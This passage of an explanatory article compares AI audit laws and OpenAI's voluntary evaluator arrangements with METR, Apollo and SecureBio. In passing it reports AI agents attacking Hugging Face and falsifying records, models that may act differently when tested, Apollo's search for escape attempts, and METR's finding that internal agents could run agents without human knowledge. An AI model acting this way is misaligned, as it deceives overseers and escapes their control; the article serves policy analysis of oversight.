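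In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The three were not satisfied with the November terms. Balesni wrote that, in his last week, he had seen external auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

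### What the law can compel

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation, but Koivula and Tlaie write that the accompanying Code of Practice requires an independent assessment in specified situations. Both can be right, because companies sign the Code voluntarily as one way to show they comply with the Act.

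The Code exempts a signatory from using an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The signatory picks the evaluator, and the Code does not create a body to accredit candidates.

The Act itself gives the European Commission a much stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not choose the evaluator and loses much of its control over the scope. But the Commission can use this power only in certain circumstances, such as when it cannot judge compliance from a company's documents, so most models may never be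 evaluated this way.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require developers to hire an auditor, but a published plan could help an auditor by providing a definite standard to compare with the company's conduct.

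Two California bills address who should do the auditing. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, but developers would have a strong reason to seek it and to look for the most lenient certifier, much as motorists in New York could choose a lenient garage. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help the public identify auditors and complain about them, but it would not give auditors access to developers.

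States can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce messages that it would not show to an invited assessor. But a lawsuit can take years, and an evaluation is supposed to find the danger before anyone is harmed.

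### Two laws that already require audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit of its compliance with the Act's duties at least once a year. The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not obstruct them. If the auditors' opinion is not fully positive, the platform must explain what it will do about their recommendations. It must also publish the audit report, but can remove confidential information. Fines for breaching the Act can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

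The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act limits the resulting conflict of interest. An audit firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A similar rule for AI would raise hard questions about Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic. However, a firm that hopes to keep a client for ten years still has a reason not to upset it. The Media Rating Council's system is stricter on this point because the council hires the accounting firm.

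New York City has a much weaker rule for software that helps choose job applicants. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, using past data that the employer or the software company usually provides.

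The rule applies only if the software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers initially decide for themselves whether it does. A company might decide that its managers only glance at the software's ranking, so it needs no audit. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such software or decided that its software doesn't count. Enforcement is difficult unless the city can inspect the hiring process.

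An AI law could fail in the same way if it required audits only for models with "dangerous" abilities and let developers decide which models had them. A developer could then avoid an audit by running a weak test. Thresholds based on company size or training compute would be cruder but easier for an outsider to check.

The table compares these two laws with OpenAI's arrangements on the five routes of influence.

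| Route | METR's Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI's November agreements | EU platform audits | New York City hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates | Negotiated with OpenAI | Set by law | Employer first judges whether the rule applies |
| Inputs | OpenAI's records, with more on request | OpenAI's records, some of which it may withhold | Legal right to data and premises | Data from the employer or software company |
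| Behaviour under test | A real incident, but agents had falsified some records | Partly covered by records of training and internal use | Covers the platform's regular operation | Mostly past hiring data |
| Choice and terms of the auditor | Invited by OpenAI, with no fee | Chosen by OpenAI | Chosen and paid by the platform, under conflict rules | Arranged by the employer or software company |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact; METR noted whether it mattered | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the effect | Compulsory, minus confidential parts | Compulsory summary |

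OpenAI's arrangements best address the problem that models may behave differently when tested. METR became involved only after agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the agents were not responding to a METR test. Apollo will likewise look for signs that models have tried to escape control during ordinary work inside the company. Such records can reveal conduct that a model might hide in a formal test, if they are complete and the model has not altered them.

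### Voluntary access or compulsory audits

Voluntary agreements have produced results that no law had yet produced. Between March and June 2026, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR study their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small group of agents without human knowledge. It published this finding even though none of the companies could have welcomed it.

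Invited evaluators can also start quickly. METR's team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the period it was investigating ended, while the company was still working out what had happened. A regulator that had to issue a formal demand and wait for lawyers to respond might have taken much longer.

Legislators would also have to know what to ask for, and evaluators are still learning this themselves. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR listed what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported:

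- permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct events
- interviews with staff
- automatic searches of the training data, for instance to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

METR added that removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed would help a deeper inquiry. A law drafted a year earlier might have guaranteed access to policy documents but left out most of this list.

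When access is voluntary, the developer can set the terms and change them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under AEF-1, a standard for working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the schedule and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

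SecureBio disclosed all this to follow AEF-1, under which evaluators should report their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The disclosure helps readers because they now know to give less weight to anything SecureBio did not find. But SecureBio could not make OpenAI wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

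New York City made audits compulsory but left employers to judge whether they needed one. The Digital Services Act gives auditors rights to data and premises, and a developer bound by a similar rule could not have limited Apollo to approved employees so easily. Legislators could also leave the methods to evaluators and set only the conditions, such as a minimum testing period, a right to interview staff and a right to tell readers when a redaction is important.

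Developers could hand over control of assessors' pay without a law requiring it. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05 percent of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. Assessors could work with a company only for a set period.

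Such a fund would not have protected SecureBio's schedule or Korbak's job. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money is not enough, and want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, as well as sanctions for companies that retaliate. Those sanctions would be hard to enforce if the companies could respond by withdrawing their contributions.
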